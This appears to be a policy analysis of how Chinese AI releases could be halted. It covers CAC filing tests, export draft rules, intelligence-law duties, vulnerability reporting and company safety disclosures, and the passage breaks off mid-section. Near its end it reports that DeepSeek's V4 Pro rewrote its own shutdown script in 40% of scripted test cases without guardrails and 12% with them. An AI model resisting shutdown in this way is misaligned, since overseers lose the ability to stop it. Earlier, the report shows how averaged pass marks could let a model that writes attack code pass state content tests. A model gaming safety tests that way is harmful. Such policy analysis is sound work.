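In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) links growing concern about risk at the time to rapid advances in capability, including in China. The companies promised to test their models for serious dangers and to be more open about what the models can do. A company could keep these commitments and still release a model that had failed its tests.

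Alibaba and Tencent recently went further, announcing that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of open weights, 观察者网 reports. Unlike a guardrail, a change to the model itself is included in the download. Such a change is difficult to make well because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. In the announcements as reported, neither company names a person or committee that must refuse the release if the attempt fails.

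Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax have made a stronger promise on paper. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later. Signatories agree to set thresholds for severe risks and not to deploy, or even develop, a model if they can't keep its risks below them. The thresholds don't have to depend on rivals' models, but each company sets its own and chooses who applies them. Neither company appears to have published a procedure as specific as DeepSeek's, which has tiers and a committee that must approve the weights.

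Moonshot does not appear to have published release rules of this kind either. The prospectus for its planned listing would be a natural place to explain who can delay a launch.

A company without a public policy may still have internal rules, and may still hold back a risky model. MiniMax restricted the release of its M4 model without a published policy comparable to DeepSeek's. An engineer with a bad test result at such a company may well find a manager willing to listen. At DeepSeek, if the model is in L2 or L3, the engineer can also point to a written rule that keeps the weights private until the committee agrees to release them.

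## Filing requirements and stop orders from regulators

The CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market by not accepting its filing, and it can order a running service to suspend. A company's founder cannot overrule it. But the tests required for filing mostly cover political and other content, and a company that only publishes model weights probably doesn't need to file. If the CAC learned of the bad cyberattack test result, it could probably stop the release within a day, but no rule clearly requires the company to report the result.

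### Which services must file

The main rules are the interim measures on generative AI services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, as the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

The filing duty depends on a service's capacity to sway or mobilise the public, which in practice takes in almost any general chatbot that the public can use. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can usually complete a shorter registration instead, so the heavier procedure falls mainly on developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It usually works as follows:

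1. The company tests its service against a national standard, or hires an outside assessor, and writes a security assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its user agreement and a description of its training data.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the service.
4. If satisfied, the provincial office forwards the case to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the decision.
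5. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch.

The 2023 measures set no deadline for the decision, so the CAC can halt a launch without formally refusing it. An official with doubts can ask for more documents, and the service stays offline in the meantime.

The CAC has less control over new versions of a model that has already passed its review. A 2024 technical document, on which the national standard builds, told companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but did not tell them to wait for a new decision from the CAC. If the model in the cyberattack example is an upgrade to a chatbot already on the list, the company may be able to launch it based on its own tests.

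### What the tests measure

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires the company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. The questions cover 31 risks in five groups. Eight of the risks concern violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, and nine concern discrimination. The rest concern commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

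The pass marks below come from the 2024 document, which the standard largely follows.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Keyword software checks the answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| A classifier, a program trained to spot bad content, checks the answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
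| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

These averages can hide a narrow but serious danger. If a company added 50 questions about writing attack code to its bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that supplied working attack code every time but answered everything else well would score about 97.5% and pass. The refusal test has the same weakness. It draws on a bank of at least 500 questions. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 asked for attack code, a sample of 300 would include about 12. A model that answered those 12 and refused the other 288 would score 96%, just above the pass mark.

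The standard does cover some dangerous uses. The risks it lists include promoting terrorism and endangering national security, so an examiner could fail a model for giving advice on a biological weapon. The 2024 document went further and told companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these abilities.

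Foreign researchers disagree about how much to read into such language. Singer and Sheehan see Chinese policy moving closer to international concerns about catastrophic risk, while the China Media Project argues that political security still comes first. It examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped write, in which advocating for human rights could count as a threat to state power. The China Media Project's argument is more convincing for filing, because the pass marks are based on content. The project also found that ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments had contributed to the standard they are tested against.

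Officials have since paid more attention to other dangers. In September 2026, China's AI regulator flagged risks from loss of control and AI in biology, and a standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Neither step appears to have added a test for dangerous abilities to the filing procedure. The procedure also tests a service only with its guardrails on.

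### Publishing weights without a public service

A company that uploads weights and offers no chatbot in China probably doesn't need to file. The 2023 measures cover anyone who provides a content-generating service, expressly including services offered through a programming interface, but they don't mention downloads. Weights generate nothing until someone runs them, and whoever runs them for the Chinese public would be the service provider.

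The CAC could argue that a developer who publishes weights for anyone to use is serving the public. The research exclusion covers only organisations that don't serve the Chinese public. No published decision appears to settle whether publishing weights counts as serving the public. The question seldom arises because most large developers also run a public service and file for that. But that filing doesn't clearly give the CAC a right to approve the publication of weights.

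The export rules cover model weights. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Companies must already register certain transfers abroad while the ministries prepare the final version, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

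*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays an explanation of the draft by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The draft sets three markers for large models:

- more than 10²⁶ calculations in training;
- more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights;
- ability in the global top ten.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 3 trillion parameters, is over the second limit. Open-source releases would still get an automatic licence, which the account described as "immediate reporting and export", so the commerce ministry would learn of a release but might not get time to examine it. The account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration. That took six days at most, which is probably too short for the ministry to have run serious safety tests of its own.

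The draft has stricter rules for some cyber technology, including a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrictions on tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It is unclear whether a general model that writes good attack code would count as malware-generating technology. If so, the ministry could forbid the upload in the example outright, but someone, most likely the company, would first have to classify the model correctly.

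Put together, the two sets of rules leave some releases almost untouched.

| What the company does | Filing with the CAC | Export rules as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an app or programming interface to the Chinese public | Required | Not an export |
| Offers the same only to users abroad | Not required | Not an export |
| Publishes weights and runs no public service | Probably not required | Registration if the technology is listed, then an automatic licence |
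| Uses the model internally in China | Not required | Not an export |

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models. Such a rule could give a regulator an explicit right to approve model weights, which the filing requirement does not provide.

### Orders to correct, suspend or remove

After launch, regulators can inspect a service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms if asked. Under the 2023 measures, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct a violation by a deadline. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The April 2023 draft included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version dropped it, so any fine has to come from other laws.

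The most important of these is the Cybersecurity Law. As amended, in force since 1 January 2026, it imposes escalating penalties on companies that fail to protect their networks.

| Case | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on the people directly responsible (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | Up to 50,000 | None |
| The company refuses to correct it, or harm results | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
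| Serious harm, such as a massive data leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Especially serious harm, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

A company that fails to stop banned content faces fines on a similar scale. In serious cases, regulators can also suspend its business, close its website or app, or revoke its licence. Closure is a much greater threat than a fine to a company like DeepSeek, since the highest fine would be about 0.01% of what it reportedly raised in its second funding round.

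These provisions don't fit the danger in the example well. The company's own network may be secure, and attack code is not obviously banned content. The law also forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, but a general coding model has many other uses. AI Safety in China noted that the amendment added a clause on AI. The clause calls for risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, but doesn't require companies to get a model approved.

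An order to suspend a "service" applies more clearly to a chatbot than to a page for downloading model weights. Officials could still get the page taken down, because few companies that depend on the CAC for permission to operate would argue over the wording. Webster writes that the government can stop a release of weights "through legal or other means", so he infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

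### How fast regulators have acted

The best-known halt just before a launch involved a share sale. Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and expected to raise about $34 billion. Four financial regulators summoned Ma and two executives on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, citing that meeting and changes in financial regulation.

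The ride-hailing company Didi shows what can happen when a company ignores a regulator's suggestion. The CAC had suggested that Didi delay its New York listing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, but Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the main app, saying that Didi had illegally collected personal information. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023.

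Regulators have used the generative AI rules against smaller companies. In June 2024 a district office of the CAC in Chongqing ordered an AI writing website to suspend its text generation for 15 days because it had produced banned content.

Once regulators decided to act against Ant and Didi, they needed days at most, and the halt at Didi lasted a year and a half. But both companies had announced their listings publicly, months ahead in Ant's case, whereas an AI company can publish weights without notice. A downloaded model also runs without its developer's servers, while Didi's app depended on Didi's.

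### The officers who answer to regulators

The Cybersecurity Law requires every network operator, including any company that runs an online service, to name a person responsible for network security. Companies that handle data that the state classifies as important must also name a data security officer. Since January 2025, this officer has had to be a member of management, with the right to report directly to regulators. A company that files an algorithm must name the person responsible for the algorithm's security.

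These officers have some personal reason to object to a launch, because individual fines fall on the "directly responsible" people, and a security officer who approved a system that then leaked the data of millions could easily be one of them. At Didi, however, the CAC fined the chairman and the president 1 million yuan each. Personal liability may therefore worry a chief executive at least as much as a security officer, which could help the officer persuade the chief executive not to launch.

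The threat is much weaker when a launch is dangerous but lawful. An officer who lets the company publish a model that writes attack code has not obviously failed to protect the company's network. If a stranger later used the model to shut down a hospital, investigators would look first for the attacker.

None of these rules gives an officer a veto over a product. An October 2023 draft of the filing standard came closest, requiring three people to sign a company's self-assessment: the legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment (a senior manager or the person responsible for network security) and the person in charge of its legal part. Under such a rule, a security officer among the three could hold up a filing by refusing to sign, although the chief executive could appoint another officer who would sign. Refusing to sign would not stop an upload that needs no filing.

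The data officer's right to report could be more useful. An officer at DeepSeek who failed to persuade Liang could take the matter to the authorities without going through him. The right covers the security of network data, so its wording doesn't extend to a cyberattack test, but a regulator would be unlikely to refuse to listen. The officer would still risk losing their job. A draft national AI law proposed by scholars added protection for whistleblowers, as AI Safety in China reported, but the draft has no legal force.

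### How companies changed the companion AI rules

Companies sometimes resist regulators successfully, at least while a rule is still a draft. On 27 December 2025, the CAC proposed rules for AI that imitates human personality and builds emotional relationships with users. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, predicted in a commentary translated by ChinAI that AI companies would collectively raise concerns.

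One of Chen's objections was to the draft's requirement that companies get separate consent before training on users' conversations. An existing standard let companies do this by default, provided that users could reach the off switch within four clicks. Chen asked readers whether they would agree if they saw a consent pop-up in ByteDance's Doubao app. Most would presumably refuse, and the companies would lose material they need to improve their models.

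The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares them with the draft. The final version covers only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft had required a human to take over in a crisis, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final version instead requires companies to provide "relevant assistance" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It is stricter than the draft on children and bans all virtual partners for minors.

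Lobbying may not have caused these changes, since officials may have seen for themselves that no company could keep enough staff on hand to take over millions of conversations. But the 2023 measures were also softened, from requiring companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate to requiring effective measures to improve it. Two lawyers who took part in consultations on the export controls also said that many of the companies' concerns had shaped the published draft.

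Companies have won changes to draft rules, but Didi's experience suggests that few would defy a stop order. Their pushback can still affect regulators' power to halt a deployment more slowly, by shaping the rules. If a future draft required state approval before anyone published powerful weights, developers would probably try to narrow the requirement, and they might succeed.

The companion rules require a provider to carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial CAC office when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The provider must also do this if the service may pose risks to national security or the public interest. This last trigger depends on danger rather than the type of product or the number of users. A similar duty for all powerful models would probably have covered the cyberattack result,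 but this one applies only to emotional companions.

### Whether regulators would learn of the danger in time

The Chinese state has the authority and means to halt almost any release, and its regulators are clearly independent of the company, but their weakness is limited information.

Incident-reporting rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Under measures in force since November 2025, an ordinary network operator must report a relatively major cybersecurity incident to the provincial CAC office within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal data meets that threshold. A bad laboratory result does not seem to count as an incident, because it has not yet harmed anyone. The 2023 measures also require a provider to report illegal content and users who break the law, but a model that has not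 launched has no users. Software flaws have separate reporting rules.

State testing before release could fill the gap. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a benchmark to evaluate models for concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. No public rule appears to require a state body to test a frontier model for cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks before release, and there appears to be no public case from 2026 of such a test delaying a release.

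Officials may still know more than the public rules suggest. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A regulator in regular contact with a company could hear about a worrying test during such talks.

Webster suggests another reason officials may feel they have time. The common view in Silicon Valley is that leading Chinese open models trail the best American ones by roughly six months, so officials may expect American companies to run into new dangers first. That expectation is reasonable for dangers that appear at a given level of ability and that the American companies disclose. It would not help with a fault specific to one Chinese model, such as a gap in its training against misuse. Officials would also still need to know,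 before a Chinese model was uploaded, that it had caught up.

In the cyberattack example, the outcome depends on whether anyone calls the CAC in the week before launch. If the engineer reached an official on Tuesday and the official understood the result, an order to wait could reach the chief executive by Wednesday. The company would almost certainly obey, and no manager would dare to lift the halt without asking the CAC. If nobody called, the CAC might first learn of the danger from the victims of an attack.

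## Legal duties to assist intelligence and security agencies

Chinese law requires companies to help intelligence and security agencies. None of the main laws requires a company to publish a model. But an agency could ask to use a model that the company has withheld from everyone else, and the company would have to keep the request secret. No case of this at an AI developer appears to be public, although the secrecy would make one hard to find.

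### What the laws require

Four laws contain the main duties.

| Law | Duty | Who can ask | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Support intelligence work | Intelligence arms of state security, the police and the military | For obstruction: discipline at work, a warning, up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Give technical support to protect national security or investigate crime | Police and state security | A fine of up to 500,000 yuan in the 2016 version |
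| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Provide data for the same purposes | Police and state security | A fine of up to 500,000 yuan |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Articles 8, 26 and 32 | Assist counter-espionage work and hand over documents, data and evidence | State security | For withholding data, the fines in the Data Security Law |

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) has the widest scope. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request necessary support, and Article 8 requires them to protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs the agencies. The law does not define "obstruct" or "intelligence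 work", or specify what form a request must take.

Article 30 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) may matter more to an AI company, because the "technical support" it requires could plausibly include running or adapting a model for an agency. This duty was in Article 28 before the latest amendment, so older commentary, such as the Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024), uses that number.

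The Data Security Law of 2021 requires the agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" before they take data from a company, but the company has no part in the approval. The law leaves the procedures to other state regulations. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that the clause, then still a draft, could be a step towards limiting the broad National Intelligence Law.

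The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) contains the plainest ban on refusing to assist. When state security agencies investigate espionage, the people and organisations concerned must provide truthful information and "may not refuse" (Article 32). Officers can also take documents and data if the head of a city-level state security agency approves, but only as far as the assignment requires. Article 11 allows them to use what they obtain only for counter-espionage, so an agency that got a model's weights this way could not lawfully use them to plan cyberattacks abroad.

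### Whether a company could refuse

Many Western analysts think a Chinese company has no real choice about assisting intelligence and security agencies. The Jamestown Foundation reads Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law as a ban on withholding data from intelligence agencies. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) says the Chinese government has a unique legal and extra-legal ability to compel companies.

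Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argues in more detail for a broad reading. China's earlier counter-espionage law mostly required people to guard against spies, while the intelligence law requires them to help gather intelligence. It doesn't authorise anyone to refuse. A company may complain if an agency exceeds its powers, perhaps only to the agency itself, but the law provides no way to suspend a demand while the complaint is considered. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help, but Tanner doubts that this protects companies much, since officers can still approach employees as citizens.

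Jeremy Daum, who writes for the website China Law Translate, argued for a narrower reading in 2024. He thinks it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people collect or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, because the penalties apply only to obstruction. The words "in accordance with law" may also make the article subject to limits in other statutes, such as the personal information law. Article 11, which describes the information that agencies should collect, concerns foreign-linked threats to national security.

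Daum is probably right that Article 7 isn't a standing order to spy for the state. That reading helps a company less once an officer makes a specific request under Article 14, and Daum accepts that a direct request would be hard to resist.

The best-known defence of the narrow reading is a 37-page opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which the telecoms equipment maker Huawei commissioned and submitted to the US communications regulator in May 2018. Zhong Lun argued that no law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor (a hidden way into Huawei's equipment), and that agencies cannot compel a company to act against its legitimate interests. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put these claims to other lawyers. One called the point about backdoors "disingenuous", because it left open how else Huawei must cooperate. Another said that Huawei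 could not refuse at all. The London firm Clifford Chance thought Zhong Lun's analysis sound, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that the firm's review came with a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks both firms wrongly assumed that Chinese courts are independent. The courts "are an arm of the state", he told Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*. Huawei's side replied that the Administrative Procedure Law lets companies sue the government, and pointed to a public directory with millions of cases. Clarke acknowledges, in a post reproduced in *Huawei* (2019), that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania also largely supported Huawei.

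The directory is good evidence that Chinese companies can sue over ordinary administrative decisions, such as a fine or a permit, but much weaker evidence that they could sue a state security agency over a secret request. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request, except by leaving China. Alibaba and Tencent's reported refusal to share loan data was a commercial dispute with far lower stakes.

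In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a statute that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The justices accepted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to cooperate with intelligence work, but they did not examine whether the company could refuse a particular request. They decided that Congress had reasonable grounds to fear that China would use ByteDance to collect Americans' data, even if China had not yet done so. The ruling shows that American judges take the risk seriously, but it is poor evidence of what happens in practice when an intelligence officer asks a Chinese company for help.

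The exact legal force of Article 7 probably matters less than the state's other leverage. A developer that successfully contested a request would still depend on the state for its filing, its export registration and its founder's freedom to travel.

### What the duties could do to a halt

The evidence for each possible effect differs a great deal.

| Possible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A company must publish a model if an agency asks | No basis in the four laws |
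| A company must keep intelligence work secret | Text of the law |
| State security can suspend an online service in an emergency | Text of the law |
| Companies in China give user data to the authorities | Documented practice |
| An agency obtains a model withheld from the public | Inference |
| Secrecy hides the fact that an agency has bypassed a halt | Inference |

In an early documented case, Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information about the emails of Shi Tao, a journalist, who received a ten-year prison sentence in 2005. Providing a model would burden a company more than providing emails, because the model is its main product and the requesting agency might want help running it.

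Suppose DeepSeek's committee refuses to publish the weights of the model that writes attack code, and a month later a state security officer asks Liang for a copy. The officer could cite Article 35 of the Data Security Law, since weights are data, or Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law if the agency wants DeepSeek to run the model for it. Liang could ask for the request in writing or offer supervised access instead of a copy, but he probably would not refuse outright. The committee might never find out, since Liang would have to keep the request secret and DeepSeek's approval rules do not clearly cover this kind of use.

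The halt would still keep the model from criminals, but a second copy on an agency's servers adds to the risk of losing control of it, particularly if the people running it have not read the test results. Foreign governments also cannot infer from a company's refusal to publish the model that no Chinese agency is using it.

An engineer who discovered that the company was secretly assisting an intelligence agency would have few safe options. Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law lets anyone report an agency that abuses its powers and forbids retaliation, but the complaint goes to other state authorities. Leaking secrets about intelligence work can lead to up to 15 days' detention, or to prosecution.

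Security agencies could also support a halt. Under Article 36 of the Counter-Espionage Law, state security agencies that find a risk such as a cyberattack normally notify other departments, which can order a company to suspend a service or remove an app. In urgent cases where delay could seriously harm national security, the agencies must themselves order the company to fix a flaw, stop a transmission or suspend a service. The service resumes once the risk has gone.

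The Article 36 power would fit fairly well if criminals were already using a hosted model to attack hospitals. It would fit less well if a test showed only that a model could help with an attack, because no attack would have happened yet. An agency could argue that the words "stop the relevant transmissions" cover an upload of weights. There is no public record of state security using Article 36 against an AI model.

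State security authorities can also bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they think those citizens could, once abroad, harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests (Article 33). In principle, this could apply to a company's chief safety researcher, who would then find it harder to discuss a dangerous model in person with colleagues overseas.

### Sharing test results with foreigners

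A Chinese company that halts a model may want to warn developers elsewhere, since they could soon face the same danger. Several laws make this risky, although none bans sharing safety tests as such.

The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage to include illegally providing "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" in collusion with a foreign organisation or individual. The US counterintelligence centre notes that the law does not define these terms (NCSC 2023). CNA's *China national security laws implications beyond borders* warns that the authorities may treat even commercial data as a state secret. A report on how well a model helps beginners make a pathogen is related to national security on any ordinary reading.

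The word "illegally" still limits the offence, because some other rule must forbid the transfer. There are several candidates:

- The law on state secrets forbids sending classified material abroad. Only the government can formally classify something, but it may not have decided about a new kind of test before the company wants to share it.
- Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval. An AI safety institute is neither, though a cautious lawyer might hesitate if the institute belonged to a government.
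- A company needs a CAC security assessment before it exports "important data". Under rules from March 2024, it can generally assume that its data is not in this category unless the authorities have told it otherwise or published a list.

In practice, organisations in China publish some worrying results, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's risk ratings and Concordia AI's findings on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Neither appears to have got into trouble for it, so summary scores seem fairly safe to share.

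Companies would probably be less willing to share the details of a failed test. Foreign experts checking a result would need the test questions, the model's answers and perhaps access to the model itself, and the answers might contain working attack code. A company's lawyer would gain nothing personally by approving the transfer and could be blamed if an official later objected. Foreign partners would therefore likely learn that a model failed a test, but not enough to reproduce the failure.

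### The rules on software vulnerabilities

Secrecy and reporting duties are most specific for software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system. In July 2021, MIIT, the CAC and the police ministry issued rules on handling them, which took effect that September. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must immediately start verifying and assessing it, and must report it to MIIT's platform within two days. The report covers the product, its version, the nature of the flaw and the harm it could do.

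The rules also restrict people who find flaws in other companies' products. They generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the maker.

AI developers now have to think about this on a larger scale, because one model can find more flaws in a week than a security team finds in a year. In an invented example, DeepSeek's new model finds 300 previously unknown flaws on a Monday, a week before release. Five are in DeepSeek's own app and 15 are in open-source components that the app uses. The other 280 are in unrelated products, including a foreign web browser and a Chinese hospital's booking software.

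The rules lead to roughly this order:

1. On Monday, DeepSeek starts to verify and repair the five flaws in its own code. It immediately tells the people who maintain the open-source components about the other 15.
2. By Wednesday, it reports all 20 to MIIT, since all of them affect its product.
3. It tells affected users about the risk and the remedy if they need to install an update.
4. It should tell the makers of the other products about the remaining 280. The rules encourage this but don't require it. Each maker within the scope of the rules then has its own two days to report to MIIT.
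5. It publishes technical details only after the makers have issued fixes.

DeepSeek could warn the browser's foreign maker about the flaw, but it could not send the full list to a foreign AI safety institute, even to prove how dangerous the model is.

MIIT may expect more than the text requires. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software, as security researchers normally do. The next month, according to Chinese press reports, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information because the company had not promptly told the ministry. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so the two-day limit may not have applied. After that case, a careful lawyer at DeepSeek would probably advise reporting all 300 flaws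 to MIIT by Wednesday.

A central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any intelligence agency. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that information from MIIT's platform reaches the Ministry of State Security. The ministry could use it to defend Chinese networks or to attack foreign ones, and outsiders usually can't tell which. A company that halts a model's release to prevent cyberattacks could therefore still contribute to some by reporting flaws as the rules require.

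The reports might also alert the government to a dangerous model that it would otherwise miss. If a developer that normally reports a few flaws a month suddenly reported 300, officials would have a strong hint. But the required report describes the flaw, not how the company found it, so officials would have to ask. MIIT would then have to tell the CAC, or use its own influence, before the following Monday.

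None of this requires DeepSeek to delay releasing the weights until the software makers have fixed the flaws. The rules forbid it to publish tools made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities, but a general-purpose model probably isn't one. DeepSeek could therefore keep the flaw in the hospital's booking software secret, as the rules require, and still release a model that can find it in an afternoon. Waiting for the fixes would make far more sense, though hospitals can take months to install an update.

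### How American powers compare

The US government can also demand secret help from companies. The FBI can use National Security Letters to obtain certain customer records and forbid the recipient to discuss the request, and surveillance law can require communications providers to help collect foreigners' messages. China's powers over exports, sanctions and foreign investment also closely parallel American ones, according to *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (Rao, 2025).

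Chinese and American companies differ more in their ability to resist government demands. Tanner contrasts China's law with the many lawsuits American companies and foundations have brought against National Security Letters and their secrecy clauses. Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for data stored in Dublin, although Congress then changed the law to require such disclosures. American companies have no general duty to report newly found software flaws to the government within two days.

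American companies can lose in court, and the government can also pressure them in other ways. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the American developer Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic publicly refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued. No Chinese developer appears to have defied a security agency this openly. If DeepSeek refused to hand over a withheld model, the public would probably not learn of the refusal or how long it lasted.

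## What Chinese companies have disclosed and held back

Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety results, and none appears to have announced that it cancelled a finished model because it was dangerous. Several have held back part of a model instead. In the clearest case, MiniMax weakened the attack skills of its M4 model before releasing it to the public in December 2026. Public accounts do not name the person or committee that made the decision.

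### How often companies publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that the nine main developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The two middle rows of this table come from subtracting the reported figures.

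| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result published only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first two rows together contain the 31 models (3.6%) with a published result. The nine in the top row matter most for halting a deployment, because they are the only ones whose results an outsider could have read before launch, in time to object.

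The count gives every release the same weight, which probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Developers often publish one model in many sizes. If a company released a flagship and nineteen small variants but published safety results only for the flagship, it would score 5% despite covering the model that matters most. The count also starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results. But even a generous correction would leave a low figure, and the count, as reported, includes no American companies for comparison.

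### Tests that stay private

China Economic Review acknowledges that a company may have tested its model even if it publishes nothing. Developers of public chatbots have almost certainly run tests for their CAC filings, but those results go to officials and mostly concern content.

DeepSeek may have gone further in private. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks, meaning dangers specific to the most capable models. Chang and Hsiao relay the story in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* and add that the evaluation's scope and timing are unknown. DeepSeek published no results. If the report is right, Liang probably had some information about these dangers more than a year before DeepSeek published its release policy, but outsiders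 cannot tell whether that information affected a launch.

Chinese companies have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, told the newspaper that American developers publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. In China, regulators and investors are reluctant to accept a model that looks risky. A published failure could give a CAC official grounds to hold up a filing, while a company risks very little by staying silent. The same incentive may lead staff to write down less internally, which would leave an ethics committee with less to review.

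State-linked testers also withhold details of their results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) rated two code-writing models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Officials may therefore know which company's model failed a test when that company's customers do not.

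### The shutdown test that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek's most revealing disclosure came from Concordia AI, which it paid to assess V4 Pro 0813, released on 13 August 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers five risk areas, the same ones as DeepSeek's policy but with chemical and biological risks treated separately. For comparison, Concordia AI also tested DeepSeek's previous version, two Chinese competitors (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

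The result that drew the most attention was that the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that these were scripted tests, not live use.

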